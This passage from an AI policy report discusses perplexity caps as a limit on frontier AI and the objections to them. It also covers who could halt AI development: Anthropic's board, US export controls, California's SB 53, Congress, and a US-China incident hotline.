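A model that gave the right continuation a probability of one in four every time would have a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. Better models have lower scores, so a limit would bar a company from going below a certain score until it had met the safety conditions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki admitting that publishing OpenAI's scores gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo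 thanked him and said this was more than Anthropic had shared.

Anthropic shared its own scores on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, offered to work with OpenAI on common measures but argued that perplexity had three drawbacks as a limit: it misses much of what makes a model capable, companies could easily game it, and it would push them towards reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for doing them well. Perplexity takes no account of that stage, so a company could obey the limit and still make its models much more capable.

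*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* suggests how much progress would escape a cap on perplexity. Ivanov took models that anyone can download and scored them on an index that combines many tests of ability. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose 52% as fast as they did for the best downloadable models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap would slow progress to about half its speed at best. Ivanov is unsure that the same would hold, since companies under a cap would put more effort into the methods it left open. Kaplan's objection therefore looks right, although half speed would still give safety researchers more time than they have now.

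### Who could stop development

As of early December 2026, nobody can stop the development of advanced AI everywhere. Each company can stop its own work, and the US government has shown that it can take a company's models off the market.

Anthropic's chief executive and board would decide whether to stop. Because the company is a public benefit corporation, the board could choose safety over profit with little risk of losing a lawsuit. The trust could act only by choosing directors who favoured a halt. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that stopping or pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. But as the Effective Altruism Forum post complained, it is unclear how the company would decide this, so the promise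 depends largely on the judgement of people who have a great deal to lose by stopping.

Amodei hopes instead to influence other companies through what he calls a "Race to the Top". In this race, Anthropic shows that careful practices are possible, and competition for staff and customers pushes its rivals to copy them. He says this works best for the company in the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company racing to stay in the lead also pushes its rivals to build powerful AI faster. Even if Amodei is right, a rival that copies Anthropic's practices can later drop them, as Anthropic dropped its own promise in February.

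The government's clearest precedent is from June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. But export controls are a poor tool for stopping a company from training a model in the United States and using it only there. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't let the state halt their work.

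Congress could create a power to stop development, and Amodei now wants a law that includes speed limits on AI that improves itself. Anthropic had already proposed in its policy framework that the government be able to block or recall dangerous AI systems. But Calvin says that a draft bill Anthropic later shared with Congress would have made it extremely hard for the government to block a system, and would have overridden important parts of state law. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the draft better. In his November essay, he argued that federal law should set a minimum and let states go further in most areas.

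An American law would still not bind developers in China. Amodei wants the two countries to coordinate on AI safety while the United States keeps its export controls. He welcomed the White House's September agreement with Beijing to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline lets each government warn the other about a dangerous system, but not order the other's companies to switch it off.
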